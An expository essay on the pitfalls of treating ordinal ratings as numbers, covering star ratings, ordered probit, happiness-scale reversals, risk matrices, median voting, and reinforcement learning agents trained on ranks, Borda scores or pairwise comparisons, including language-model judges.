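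Another drawback is that ratings can crowd into the top grade. In the three-grade equilibrium, the best grade covers 53 per cent of borrowers and the worst only 13 per cent. Investors know how broad the top grade is, so it doesn't mislead them. Biswas and colleagues distinguish this from rating inflation, in which ratings are too high on average and naive investors believe them. But even readers who understand the crowding learn little from a top grade. If customers used five star levels equally often, each rating would carry 2.3 bits of information. If 80 per cent of ratings were five stars and the other four levels made up 10, 4, 3 and 3 per cent, each rating would carry only about 1.1 bits on average, slightly more than the 1 bit from two equally common grades.

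An agency or school that publishes only grades can limit the loss of detail by keeping the exact figures, which let it redraw the boundaries or release more detail later. A review site that collects only stars has no more detailed rating from any one customer, so it usually averages the stars from many customers. This treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five.

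## What goes wrong when grades are averaged as numbers

Suppose three viewers give one film 3, 3 and 3 stars, and give another 2, 2 and 5. Both films average 3. If we score the top grade 9 instead of 5, the second film's average rises to 4.33, which is higher than the first's. If we instead score the five grades 1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, the second film's average falls to 2.67, which is lower than the first's. All these scorings keep the grades in the same order, so if the stars are only ordinal, a claim about which average is higher fails Suppes's test of meaningfulness. The median grades are 3 for the first film and 2 for the second, and the first film's median stays higher under any scoring that keeps the grades in order.

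To see what decides the winner, we can compare the share of viewers who rated each film above each grade. All three viewers rated the first film above 2, but only one rated the second film above 2, and that viewer also rated it above 3 and 4. So the first film is ahead by two thirds of the step from 2 to 3, and the second is ahead by one third of the distance from 3 to 5. The first film wins if the step from 2 to 3 is more than half the distance from 3 to 5, which we can't determine from the viewers' stars.

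### The threshold model

Statisticians often handle this problem by modelling how people arrive at a grade. In the threshold model, each person has an opinion that can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, which researchers cannot see. Cut-off points called thresholds divide the scale into intervals, and the person reports the interval that contains her opinion. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, give the probability of grade k as

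P(grade k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

where τₖ is the threshold at the top of grade k, η is the group's average opinion, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. If the thresholds between poor, fair and good are at −1 and 1, a group with an average of 0 gives 16 per cent poor, 68 per cent fair and 16 per cent good. A group with an average of 0.5 gives 7, 62 and 31 per cent.

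Ordered probit regression starts from the grades people gave and finds the thresholds and averages that best account for them. Bürkner and Vuorre use a 2006 survey that asked Americans whether the government should fund stem-cell research.

| Religious belief | Definitely not | Probably not | Probably | Definitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25 | 41 | 135 | 71 |
| Liberal | 23 | 31 | 113 | 122 |

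If we set the moderates' average at 0 and their standard deviation at 1, the thresholds that fit their answers are −1.33, −0.70 and 0.64. "Probably" then covers more than twice as much of the scale as "probably not". With the same thresholds, an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1.23 reproduce the liberals' answers almost exactly. So the liberals favour funding more on average but also differ more among themselves. The simplest ordered probit would not show this wider spread, because it gives every group the same standard deviation.

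### False alarms, misses and reversals

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" items, as psychologists call graded questions. According to the slides *Ordinal Models*, 68 of the articles analysed such data, and all 68 treated the grades as amounts. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can lead researchers to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss a real one, or get its direction wrong.

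All three errors occur in a made-up example with four films. The thresholds are evenly spaced at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and any opinion above 4.5 gets five stars.

| Film | Average opinion | Standard deviation of opinions | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.07 | 0.5 | 4.07 |
| B | 4.50 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| C | 5.00 | 0.5 | 4.84 |
| D | 5.00 | 2.5 | 4.07 |

Viewers disagree strongly about film D. Its fans can't give more than five stars, but its critics have four lower grades to choose from, so its average falls well below the average opinion. Comparing averages suggests a difference between D and C that doesn't exist, misses a real difference between D and A, and puts D and B in the wrong order. Collecting more ratings would only make the false difference between D and C look more certain. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging the answers to several graded questions does not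 remove these errors.

In *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), Kruschke applied ordered probit and averaging to real star ratings of 30 films, and the two methods ranked the films quite differently. Ordered probit put film 10 well above film 26, while the averages put it below. He recommends watching film 10 first, because ordered probit matched the spread of stars much better than a normal curve fitted directly to the star ratings.

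I don't think the better fit settles which film people liked more. We can calculate an average without assuming that stars follow a normal curve. The threshold model, however, includes enthusiasm for film D that no viewer could report. That estimate depends on the low ratings and on the assumption that opinions spread equally far in both directions. Engineers who fit reward models to graded feedback have to make a similar assumption.

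### Can relabelling reverse any finding about happiness?

Economists have argued about this most in research on happiness, where surveys typically offer answers such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that we can almost never tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average.

Suppose happiness in group A follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and in group B one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Group A is happier on average. If we replace every value h with e^h and transform the thresholds the same way, everyone still gives the same answer, so the new scale fits the survey as well as the old one. But the average of e^h is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of h. This is 2.72 for group A and 3.08 for group B, so group B now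 has the higher average, because the new scale stretches the top of the range, where there is a larger share of group B.

Bond and Lang show that a transformation of this kind, or its mirror image, which stretches the bottom, can reverse the order of any two normal distributions with different means and variances. Without an assumption about the shape of the distributions, two groups can be firmly ranked only under extreme conditions. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, explain that if a survey offers only "happy" and "unhappy", a firm ranking requires everyone in one group to answer "happy" and everyone in the other to answer "unhappy". In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known results, including those on marriage, disability and age. They compared the skewness needed for these reversals with that of American incomes and wealth, and saw no reason to think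 a normal distribution more plausible than one shaped like those of income and wealth.

One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans did not become happier on average as the country grew richer. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reanalysed the same data for 1973 to 2006. For each unit increase in the logarithm of national income per person, the share of people who were "very happy" fell by 5.4 percentage points and the share who were "not too happy" fell by 2.5 points. If "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are scored 1, 2 and 3, the first change outweighs the second and average happiness falls slightly. Average happiness rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

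Kaiser and Vendrik grant that a ratio of 2.11 might seem plausible. But even if the upper step shrinks to nothing, the rise in happiness is not statistically significant, and neither was the original fall. They also show that, in general, relabelling can reverse an effect only if the effect raises the share of people above some boundaries and lowers it above others. If growth had moved people up across both boundaries, no scoring could have turned that into a fall.

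The two sides disagree partly because they allow different things to vary. Kaiser and Vendrik change only the value of each grade, while Bond and Lang also let happiness vary among people who give the same answer. For example, growth might make very happy people much happier without changing their answers. Kaiser and Vendrik describe reversals that rely on such changes as highly speculative. That seems fair, but the survey answers don't rule these reversals out.

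Liu and Netzer looked for the missing evidence in how quickly people answer. Someone whose happiness is far from a threshold should find the question easy and answer quickly. In their online survey of about 8,000 people, those who chose "rather happy" and later refined this to "very happy" had answered the first question faster than those who refined it to "moderately happy". With two possible answers, response times supported the usual rankings of groups on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They often did not support the rankings on patience, and the results for overall happiness were mixed. With three possible answers the method was inconclusive, because a person in the middle grade moves closer to one threshold as she moves away from the other.

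### How evenly people use a scale

If people space the grades fairly evenly, extreme relabellings matter less. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the grades had seemed. The researchers measured unevenness as C, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring grades divided by its largest possible value. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale.

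The researchers' preferred estimate of the average was 0.17, and very few people exceeded 0.5. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. In one of these methods, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which showed how much actual height each step covered.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, and treat values of C up to about 0.20 as plausible. But an 11-grade scale with a C of 0.20 can be fairly uneven, with half its steps four times as large as the other half. Their conclusion is safer for averages over many people than for one person's ratings, because individuals' quirks seemed largely unrelated and should partly cancel out.

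We can use C to judge the earlier examples. Scoring the film grades 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 gives a C of 0.50, which is extreme, but scoring them 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4 gives 0.19. The ratio of 2.11 that reverses the Easterlin result gives 0.36. That is above the plausible range, although Kaiser and Vendrik think people use three-grade scales less evenly than longer ones.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,522 estimated effects. For each effect, they looked for the scoring closest to even spacing that would change the result.

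| Result | With plausible scorings | With any increasing scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates whose direction can reverse | about 25% | about 60% |
| Significant main findings that can lose significance | 15% | 24% |
| Non-significant main findings that can become significant | 30% | 60% |
| Average effect of unemployment, as a multiple of that of log income | −2 to −5 | −1 to −10 |

The first row makes the published findings look weaker than they are, because four fifths of the estimates are for background variables that the papers never printed. Plausible scorings reversed the direction of almost none of the main findings that were significant at the 5 per cent level. Findings that only just reached that level were much less secure, since about 85 per cent of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance. Findings about attitudes to risk and trust, which economists also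 measure with graded questions, were at least as vulnerable to reversal as those about wellbeing.

Averaged grades are a less reliable guide to the size of an effect than to its direction. Using a survey of 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. If the grades are evenly spaced, someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year. If the spacing can be uneven, with a C of up to 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A government could reasonably conclude from such data that unemployment makes people unhappy, but it should not use the dollar figure to set compensation.

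### Risk matrices

Risk managers often multiply grades instead of averaging them. A risk matrix is a table that sets each risk's priority from its grades for likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) notes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that organisations use them for problems as varied as terrorism, road building and climate change, but that few researchers have rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

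Suppose a company grades the likelihood and severity of each risk from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Each likelihood grade covers 20 percentage points, and each severity grade covers £200,000. The company multiplies the two grades to get a priority score.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Grades | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 21% | £210,000 | 2 and 2 | 4 | £44,100 |
| Fire | 19% | £590,000 | 1 and 3 | 3 | £112,100 |

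The fire's expected loss is two and a half times the flood's, but the matrix ranks the flood higher because the flood is just above two boundaries and the fire is just below two.

The order can also depend on which end of the scale is numbered 1. An article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) that reviewed 30 papers recommending risk matrices describes two common scoring conventions. If the company made 1 the worst grade instead of 5, the flood would score 4 × 4 = 16 and the fire 5 × 3 = 15. Lower scores would now be more urgent, so the fire would come first. Multiplying grades requires a natural zero as well as equal steps, and grades have neither.

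According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), Cox proved that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. This can happen when likelier risks do less damage. Suppose each risk's probability and its loss in millions of pounds add up to 0.75, and the matrix grades each as high or low, with cutoffs at 50 per cent and £500,000. A 60 per cent chance of losing £150,000 has one high grade and an expected loss of £90,000. A 35 per cent chance of losing £400,000 has no high grades and an expected loss of £140,000. Risks with one high grade always have a smaller expected loss here than risks with none, so a manager who uses the matrix to compare the two kinds will always be wrong, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time.

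Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu say that a matrix can still help people discuss risks and separate the high ones from the low. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying on such rankings, partly because they can hide that one risk is many times larger than the rest. A manager who has figures for chance and loss, as in these examples, should multiply them. If she has only verbal ratings, the matrix can't supply the missing amounts.

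### Rules that use only the order

One remedy is to use the median grade, since giving the grades different numbers in the same order can't change which of two medians is higher. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki based a voting method called majority judgement on this idea. Voters grade each candidate in words, such as "good" or "poor", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If two candidates tie, the counters remove one median grade from each and repeat this until the medians differ.

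The median ignores how far the other grades are from the middle. Suppose 51 voters call one candidate "fair" and 49 call her "excellent", while 51 call her rival "good" and 49 call him "terrible". The rival wins on the median. Any scoring that spaces the grades fairly evenly would favour the first candidate, and many people would agree with that result.

When films are ranked by median, a film can also lose because of ratings from people who preferred it. The first of the two films at the start of this section has the higher median, 3 against 2. Suppose two more viewers each give the first film 5 stars and the second film 4. The first film's ratings are now 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 and the second's are 2, 2, 4, 4, 5. The medians are 3 and 4, so the second film wins because two people who preferred the first one took part. The averages correctly shift in the first film's favour, from a tie to 3.8 against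 3.4.

Medians are also too coarse to rank products on many websites. If 80 per cent of a site's ratings are five stars, most products will have a median of five, and their order will depend on the rule for breaking ties. Comparing medians also makes sense only if people mean the same thing by "good".

### When averaging is harmless

Averages are safest when one option has at least as large a share of its ratings above every grade boundary as the other, and a larger share above at least one. That option then has the higher average under any scoring that gives higher grades higher numbers. With only two grades, one option always meets this condition unless the two tie, so averaging thumbs up as 1 and thumbs down as 0 can't produce a ranking that another such scoring would reverse.

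Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for this pattern before comparing averages or medians. They imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 college students how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

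With scores from 1 to 5, the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75. The pattern does not hold, because more Marines than students are always sad. But if the other steps stay equal, the step from "often" to "always" would have to be 9.7 times as large as each of the others to reverse the order of the averages. That gives a C of about 0.7, far beyond what Kaiser and Lepinteur found, so it is reasonable to say the students are sadder on average. A college or an army that wants to find people in serious distress should look at the last column instead, where the Marines are worse off.

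## Learning agents that receive only ranks or comparisons

A standard reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error how to earn rewards. It adds up the rewards it receives over time and averages these totals over the possible chance outcomes. Neither operation is defined on ranks, so engineers who build learning agents face the same problem as researchers who average survey answers. If a robot's results are only "good", "fair" or "poor", a good result plus a poor one has no total, and an engineer has to invent numbers or find some other way to compare policies.

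The agent's behaviour can depend on the invented numbers. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example with two states. In state 1, the agent can take a safe action, which earns a small reward and keeps it there, or a greedy action, which earns a big reward but half the time moves it to state 2, where it earns nothing for one turn and then returns to state 1. Each turn's reward counts half as much as the previous turn's.

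| Big, small and no reward | Value of always playing safe | Value of always being greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 18 | 16 |

Both sets of numbers put the rewards in the same order, but the best policy is greedy with the first set and safe with the second. With only two levels of reward, any two numbers in the right order give the same best policy. Similarly, ranking items by their average thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating gives the same result whichever two numbers are used, as long as thumbs up gets the higher one.

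When a task can end, adding the same amount to every turn's reward can change which behaviour is best, as Weng notes in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose an agent gets −1 for every turn it spends in a maze and nothing after it leaves. It does best by leaving quickly. If we add 2 to the reward for each turn, it gets 1 per turn and does best by staying forever. Tasks like this need a meaningful zero as well as meaningful differences, so a cardinal scale is not enough.

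### Counting rewards instead of adding them

Researchers looked for alternatives to numerical rewards long before this. Mitten replaced the reward at each stage with a preference order over outcomes. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* extends his approach to processes that never end, and proves that if any policy is optimal, then some policy that always uses the same rule is optimal. But an engineer who has only ranked the individual rewards still needs a way to rank long sequences of them.

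Weng's ordinal decision process keeps the states, actions and probabilities of a standard problem but replaces the numerical rewards with ordered grades. The agent can't add grades, so it counts how many of each a policy is expected to produce, such as 6 good results, 3 fair and 1 poor. As with survey answers, one policy is clearly better than another if it produces at least as many results at or above every grade, and more at or above some grade. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. We could rank those pairs by the number of top grades and use lower grades only to break ties, but then one extra good result would outweigh a hundred fair ones.

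Weng proves that it is hard to do better than this without bringing amounts back. The proof assumes a complete and transitive ranking of the counts that ignores whatever two policies have in common. It also assumes that any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any disadvantage. Under these conditions, each grade can be given a number such that adding up the numbers gives the same ranking. An engineer who accepts the conditions therefore has to accept such numbers, but can choose where they come from.

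Weng suggests taking the values of the grades from a reference set of results. The value of a grade is the share of the reference set that it equals or beats. If the set is 50 per cent poor, 40 per cent fair and 10 per cent good, the three grades are worth 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so the step from poor to fair is four times the step from fair to good. This is a form of rank encoding, and it resembles how people value money according to the theory of decision by sampling. If the reference set contains equal numbers of each grade, the method gives the usual evenly spaced scores. As Weng acknowledges, the engineer must now choose a reference set instead of rewards, though a reference set is easier to interpret.

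### Choosing by a quantile

An agent can also judge a policy by its median result or another quantile. The 5 per cent quantile, for example, is the result that the policy equals or beats about 95 per cent of the time. *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty (1988)* studied this rule and the reverse, in which the agent fixes a target and maximises its chance of beating it. Neither rule is affected by changing the numbers assigned to outcomes, as long as their order stays the same. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization* treats judging a choice by its worst possible outcome and judging it by its best as the two extreme cases of the quantile rule.

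Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, show how to find the best policy by this standard. Their method starts with a target in the middle of the ranked outcomes and finds the policy most likely to beat it. It raises the target if that policy's chance is high enough and lowers the target otherwise. With 1,000 ranked outcomes, about ten rounds are enough. Each round is an ordinary learning problem with a reward of 1 for beating the target and 0 for missing it, so the choice of numbers doesn't affect which policy is best.

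Quantiles are useful when most results matter more than the average. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, mention that Amazon runs its cloud services by the 99.9 per cent quantile, because it wants nearly every customer to have good service. They also developed a version that learns by trial and error, and tested it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

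The drawback is that quantiles violate the independence axiom, which can make an agent change its plans. In an example of Weng's, an agent in some state can choose between two plans:

- Plan A gives a poor result 48 per cent of the time and a good one 52 per cent of the time.
- Plan B gives a poor result 38 per cent of the time and a fair one 62 per cent of the time.

Plan A has a better median result (good) than plan B (fair). Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent reaches this state, and if it doesn't, the agent gets a poor result 60 per cent of the time and a fair one 40 per cent of the time. Before the toss, plan A has a 54 per cent chance of a poor result, so its median is poor. Plan B has only a 49 per cent chance of a poor result, so its median is fair. The agent therefore plans to choose B, but when it reaches the state it prefers A. Gilbert and Weng make their agent keep to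 its original plan, which was also the best response for the woman who gave the usual answers to Allais's questions.

### The Borda score

An agent can also compare its options directly. The Borda score, named after a voting method, is an option's average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival:

B(a) = average over the rivals b of [P(a beats b) + ½ P(a ties with b)]

To work this out, the agent records each option's results and calculates how often a random result from one record would beat a random result from another. It doesn't have to try two options at the same moment.

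The Borda score can disagree with the average even in very small samples. In an example from *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019), one action produced 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another produced 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but a random result from it beats a random result from the other only a third of the time. Joppen and Fürnkranz say that which comparison to use depends on the problem.

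An option's Borda score also depends on what else is available. Suppose option X gives 5 on 60 per cent of tries and 1 on the rest, while option Y always gives 3. X wins 60 per cent of the time, so the agent chooses it. If we add option Z, which always gives 2, X still beats each rival 60 per cent of the time and scores 0.6. Y beats X 40 per cent of the time and always beats Z, so it scores 0.7. The agent switches to Y because Z was added, even though it would never choose Z. The choices of Wedell's participants shifted in a similar way when he added a gamble slightly worse than one of the two they were considering.

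### Ordinal agents in simple games

Around 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt put the Borda score into two standard learning methods. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. Their ordinal version works as follows:

1. For each action in each state, the agent stores how often it expects to receive each grade of reward from then on.
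2. After taking an action, it adds the grade it received to the discounted counts stored for the best action in the new state.
3. It moves its old counts for the original action part of the way towards this total, much as an ordinary learner moves its estimate of an amount.
4. It turns the counts into shares and chooses the action with the highest Borda score.

For larger problems, neural networks predict the counts, so the agent doesn't need to have visited every state.

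Zap and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on swinging up a jointed arm. The ordinal agents eventually did about as well as the standard ones, though their training could take up to about two and a half times as much computing time. They then subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100. With these rewards, after 1,000 attempts at the arm task, the standard neural network succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, while the ordinal one succeeded nearly every time. This change affects only the zero point and unit of the reward scale, so the experiment shows that standard learners can be sensitive to how rewards are scaled, but doesn't test whether the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards contain useful information.

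Joppen and Fürnkranz adapted tree search, which programs such as AlphaGo used to plan moves in Go, to use only the ranking of results. Tree search builds a tree of possible moves, plays out many continuations, and usually rates each move by its average result. In a game where the player must jump over deadly gaps, a few deaths can lower the average for jumping so much that the program stands still and never makes progress. The ordinal version rates moves by their Borda scores, so it jumps if jumping leads to a better result more often than a worse one.

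A longer version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) compares five programs on seven video games, with four limits on how far each could simulate ahead. The ordinal program had an average rank of 1.6 and standard tree search 2.5. In one game, where both always won with the largest limit, the ordinal program averaged 72.5 points and the standard one 44.4. In another, with the same limit, the standard program won 75 per cent of the time and the ordinal one 62.5 per cent. The standard program's results depended on how the researchers turned wins, losses and points into a single number. They thought it would probably do better with other numbers, so the experiment compares ranks with one reasonable set of rewards rather than the best possible set.

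Storing results for each move makes ordinal search more efficient than an earlier method that compared moves in pairs. With ten moves, that method needed 45 comparisons to cover every pair, while the ordinal program needs to try each move only once. But the records can grow very long if random noise makes almost every score different. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz, 2019) solved this by sorting scores into ordered categories and adding categories as a move gets more trials, so the program makes fine distinctions only about the moves it has explored most.

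### Cures and deaths

The best-known argument for ordinal rewards comes from medicine. Suppose a treatment can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead, in that order of preference. If an engineer scores these outcomes 1, 0 and −99, an agent that maximises the average score will treat patients whenever it expects more than 99 cures for each death. Changing the score for death changes this threshold, but with any finite score, enough cures will outweigh a death. Zap and colleagues point out that numerical rewards could rule out such trades only with an infinite penalty.

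An agent that only ranks the outcomes and compares actions by Borda score still weighs one cure equally against one death, although nobody chose that rate. Without treatment, the patient's condition stays the same. Treatment beats this outcome when it cures the patient and loses to it when it kills her. The agent will therefore accept a treatment that cures 51 per cent of patients and kills 49 per cent, as Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge. It would make the same decision if cure, no change and death were scored 1, 0 and −1.

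Joppen and Fürnkranz's solution is to compare treatments in stages. The agent first looks only at whether patients died, and drops any treatment with significantly more deaths than the best one. It then compares the remaining treatments using all the outcomes. They tested this on 500 simulated patients with four options, where wellbeing ran from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health:

- a treatment that kills 20 per cent of patients and gives the rest perfect health
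- a treatment that kills 80 per cent and gives the rest perfect health
- no treatment, which leaves wellbeing at 0.6
- a mild treatment, which raises it to 0.7

| Method | Average wellbeing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical average | 0.78 | 80 |
| Borda score | 0.78 | 84 |
| Deaths first, then everything else | 0.70 | 2 |

The figures for the first two methods come from the settings that gave the highest wellbeing, and those for the staged method from the setting with the fewest deaths. The treatment that kills 20 per cent has the highest average, 0.8, and also beats every other option 80 per cent of the time if ties count as half, so both simple methods favour it. But if we scored death as −1 instead of 0, its average would fall to 0.6, and the numerical agent would choose the mild treatment too. So in this example, choosing a better number would also have prevented most of the deaths.

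The staged method works because someone has told the agent that death is much further from the other outcomes than they are from one another. The original ranking left out this information about distance. The method takes the difference to an extreme by comparing deaths first and using the other outcomes only to break ties, like the person who puts health first and considers money only when health is equal. If doing nothing killed nobody, an agent with enough data would reject a treatment that cured everyone but killed one patient in a million. With less data, it would keep the treatment because the difference in deaths would not be significant. The number of deaths it accepts in exchange for cures therefore depends on the number of patients and the strictness of the statistical test.

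### Learning from comparisons at each step

The ordinal agents described so far receive a grade for each result. It may be easier for a person to say which of two results is better, and Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, shows how an agent can learn from nothing but such comparisons. The agent makes several attempts at a task from the same starting point. At chosen moments, a judge compares every pair of attempts still running, looking only at what happens from that moment on. The judge gives an attempt +1 if it does better than the other, −1 if it does worse and 0 if they tie. An action's advantage, which determines how the agent changes its policy, is the average of these results:

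advantage of attempt i at time t = (sum of its comparison results at time t) / (number of other attempts still running)

Suppose four attempts earn 10, 12, 12 and 50 points. The best beats all the others and gets an advantage of 1. The worst gets −1. The two that tie each win once, lose once and draw once, so they get 0. The agent becomes more likely to repeat the action taken in the best attempt and less likely to repeat the one taken in the worst. If the best attempt had earned 5,000 points instead of 50, the advantages would be the same.

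Yu proves that, on average, this update matches a standard one except in two ways. The standard update uses an attempt's return, which is all the reward it earns from a given moment on. Yu's method replaces the return with its win rate, which is its chance of beating the return of another attempt still running at that moment, minus its chance of losing. The method also gives less weight to late moments that few attempts reach, because there may be no other attempt to compare against.

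Any strictly increasing transformation of the returns therefore leaves the update unchanged, but transforming the individual rewards that make up the returns can change it. Rewards of 3 and 0 add up to less than rewards of 2 and 2, but squaring each reward first gives totals of 9 and 8, which reverses the order. The judge must therefore be able to assess a whole stretch of behaviour, which may require weighing early successes against later failures.

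In tasks without chance, the best policy is stable under this method, and if a policy can be improved by changing one of its actions, the update favours the change. But chance can make the method prefer the worse of two actions. In Yu's counterexample, one action always gives 0, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action loses 1.1 on average, but it wins 90 per cent of the comparisons and loses 10 per cent. Its win rate, counted as wins minus losses, is therefore 0.8, and the agent learns to choose it, as it would even if the −20 were −20 million.

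### How well comparisons work in practice

Yu tested the method on six standard tasks, most of them with simulated robots, and registered the main analyses in advance. A program made the comparisons by checking which attempt had the higher true return. The table shows average final scores on three of the tasks. GRPO, a method developed for training language models, scores each attempt relative to others in its group, but it uses reward amounts. PPO, another standard method, also learns to predict how much reward each state will lead to.

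| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons with a critic | GRPO with amounts | PPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 262 | 258 | 252 | 235 |
| Hopping on one leg (Hopper) | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,914 | 1,761 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 1,481 | 2,196 | 1,622 | 4,488 |

The critic uses the Bradley-Terry model to learn from the same comparisons and predict which of two states will lead to the better result. Subtracting its predictions helps separate the effect of a good action from that of a lucky starting position. PPO's score for landing comes from a longer run, in which the basic comparison method again scored 262.

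The comparison method did not do significantly worse than GRPO on any task, but results varied so much between runs that Yu could show the two methods were equivalent to within 10 per cent only for landing. On the running task, PPO scored about three times as much as the basic comparison method and twice as much as the version with a critic. Having reward amounts can't explain this gap by itself, because GRPO had them too and scored only 1,622. PPO's advantage seems to come from using the amounts to learn how much each state is worth.

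The method also works with far fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of attempts at every tenth step, instead of at every step, used about 10 per cent of the comparisons and hardly affected the results of the basic version. Mistakes by the judge do less harm in close cases. Reversing a random 25 per cent of the comparisons cut the landing score from 262 to 70, but the score was 258 when the same share of mistakes fell mainly on close cases. Real judges probably make most of their mistakes in close cases.

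Yu then used two Gemini 3.5 language models as judges. They read descriptions of landings and either scored each one from 0 to 10 or compared them. Yu counted a judgement as accurate if it agreed with the order of the true returns, and counted ties as half right.

| Judge | Scoring each landing | Ranking a group | Comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

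Comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than scores. The stronger model, Flash, was worse at scoring partly because it gave so many landings a 0 or a 9 that half the pairs tied, even though it had eleven grades available.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes were reasonable. The task's built-in reward gives no landing bonus while the engines are still firing slightly, even if the craft is standing on the ground. The judges had been told only that it should come to rest on the pad. This supports Yu's argument for comparisons, since the built-in reward included a detail that nobody had stated as a goal.

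Training an agent on a language model's comparisons was harder. Yu added a requirement that the built-in reward ignores, which was that the craft land on the left half of the pad. In a first trial every attempt crashed, because the descriptions left out the craft's speed and the language model couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a violent crash. With better descriptions, 99 per cent of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52 per cent for PPO trained on the built-in reward. But only 27 per cent of all attempts landed, compared with 92 per cent when a program made the same comparisons without error. The language model's accuracy was close to chance when it compared two similar crashes, and early in training nearly all attempts are similar crashes. These five runs on one task show that a language model's comparisons can teach a requirement missing from the reward,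 but not yet that they can replace the reward.

### When win rates go round in a circle

Even with a perfect judge, win rates may fail to give a preference order. Imagine three dice, each with three equally likely results:

- die A gives 2, 4 or 9
- die B gives 1, 6 or 8
- die C gives 3, 5 or 7

Die A beats die B in five of the nine possible pairs of results, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Each die averages 5, so an agent that maximises the average is indifferent between them. An agent that always prefers the likelier winner has circular preferences, and someone could exploit it with a money pump. Gilbert and Weng point out that rules based on the probability of winning belong to a family of decision rules that allow such cycles.

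The Borda score removes the cycle by averaging each die's win rate against the other two. Each die beats one of them 5/9 of the time and the other 4/9, so all three tie at ½. Yu's method compares each action with the agent's current behaviour, so its updates can keep changing direction. If the agent mostly rolls A, the update shifts it towards C. Once it mostly rolls C, the update shifts it towards B, and then back towards A.

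The cycle can also hide a large difference in value. If we replace the 9 on die A with 900, the win rates stay the same, but A's average rises to 302. Ranking the dice by median always gives a consistent order, with B first at 6, C next at 5 and A last at 4. But it places A below B even though A beats B more often than not, and changing the 9 to 900 doesn't affect it. An agent that uses only ranks can't correct this without information about how good a 900 is.

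### Badly scaled rewards and rare disasters

Ignoring the size of rewards protects an agent when the sizes are wrong. Yu tested this with choices among five options, some of which had misleading or extreme rewards. The table shows in how many of 20 runs the agent ultimately chose the option with the highest average.

| Rewards | Raw amounts | Amounts rescaled as in GRPO | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
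| Ordinary random variation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Occasional extreme values | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| All rewards multiplied by 1,000 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Frequent small wins and rare large losses | 20 | 0 | 0 |

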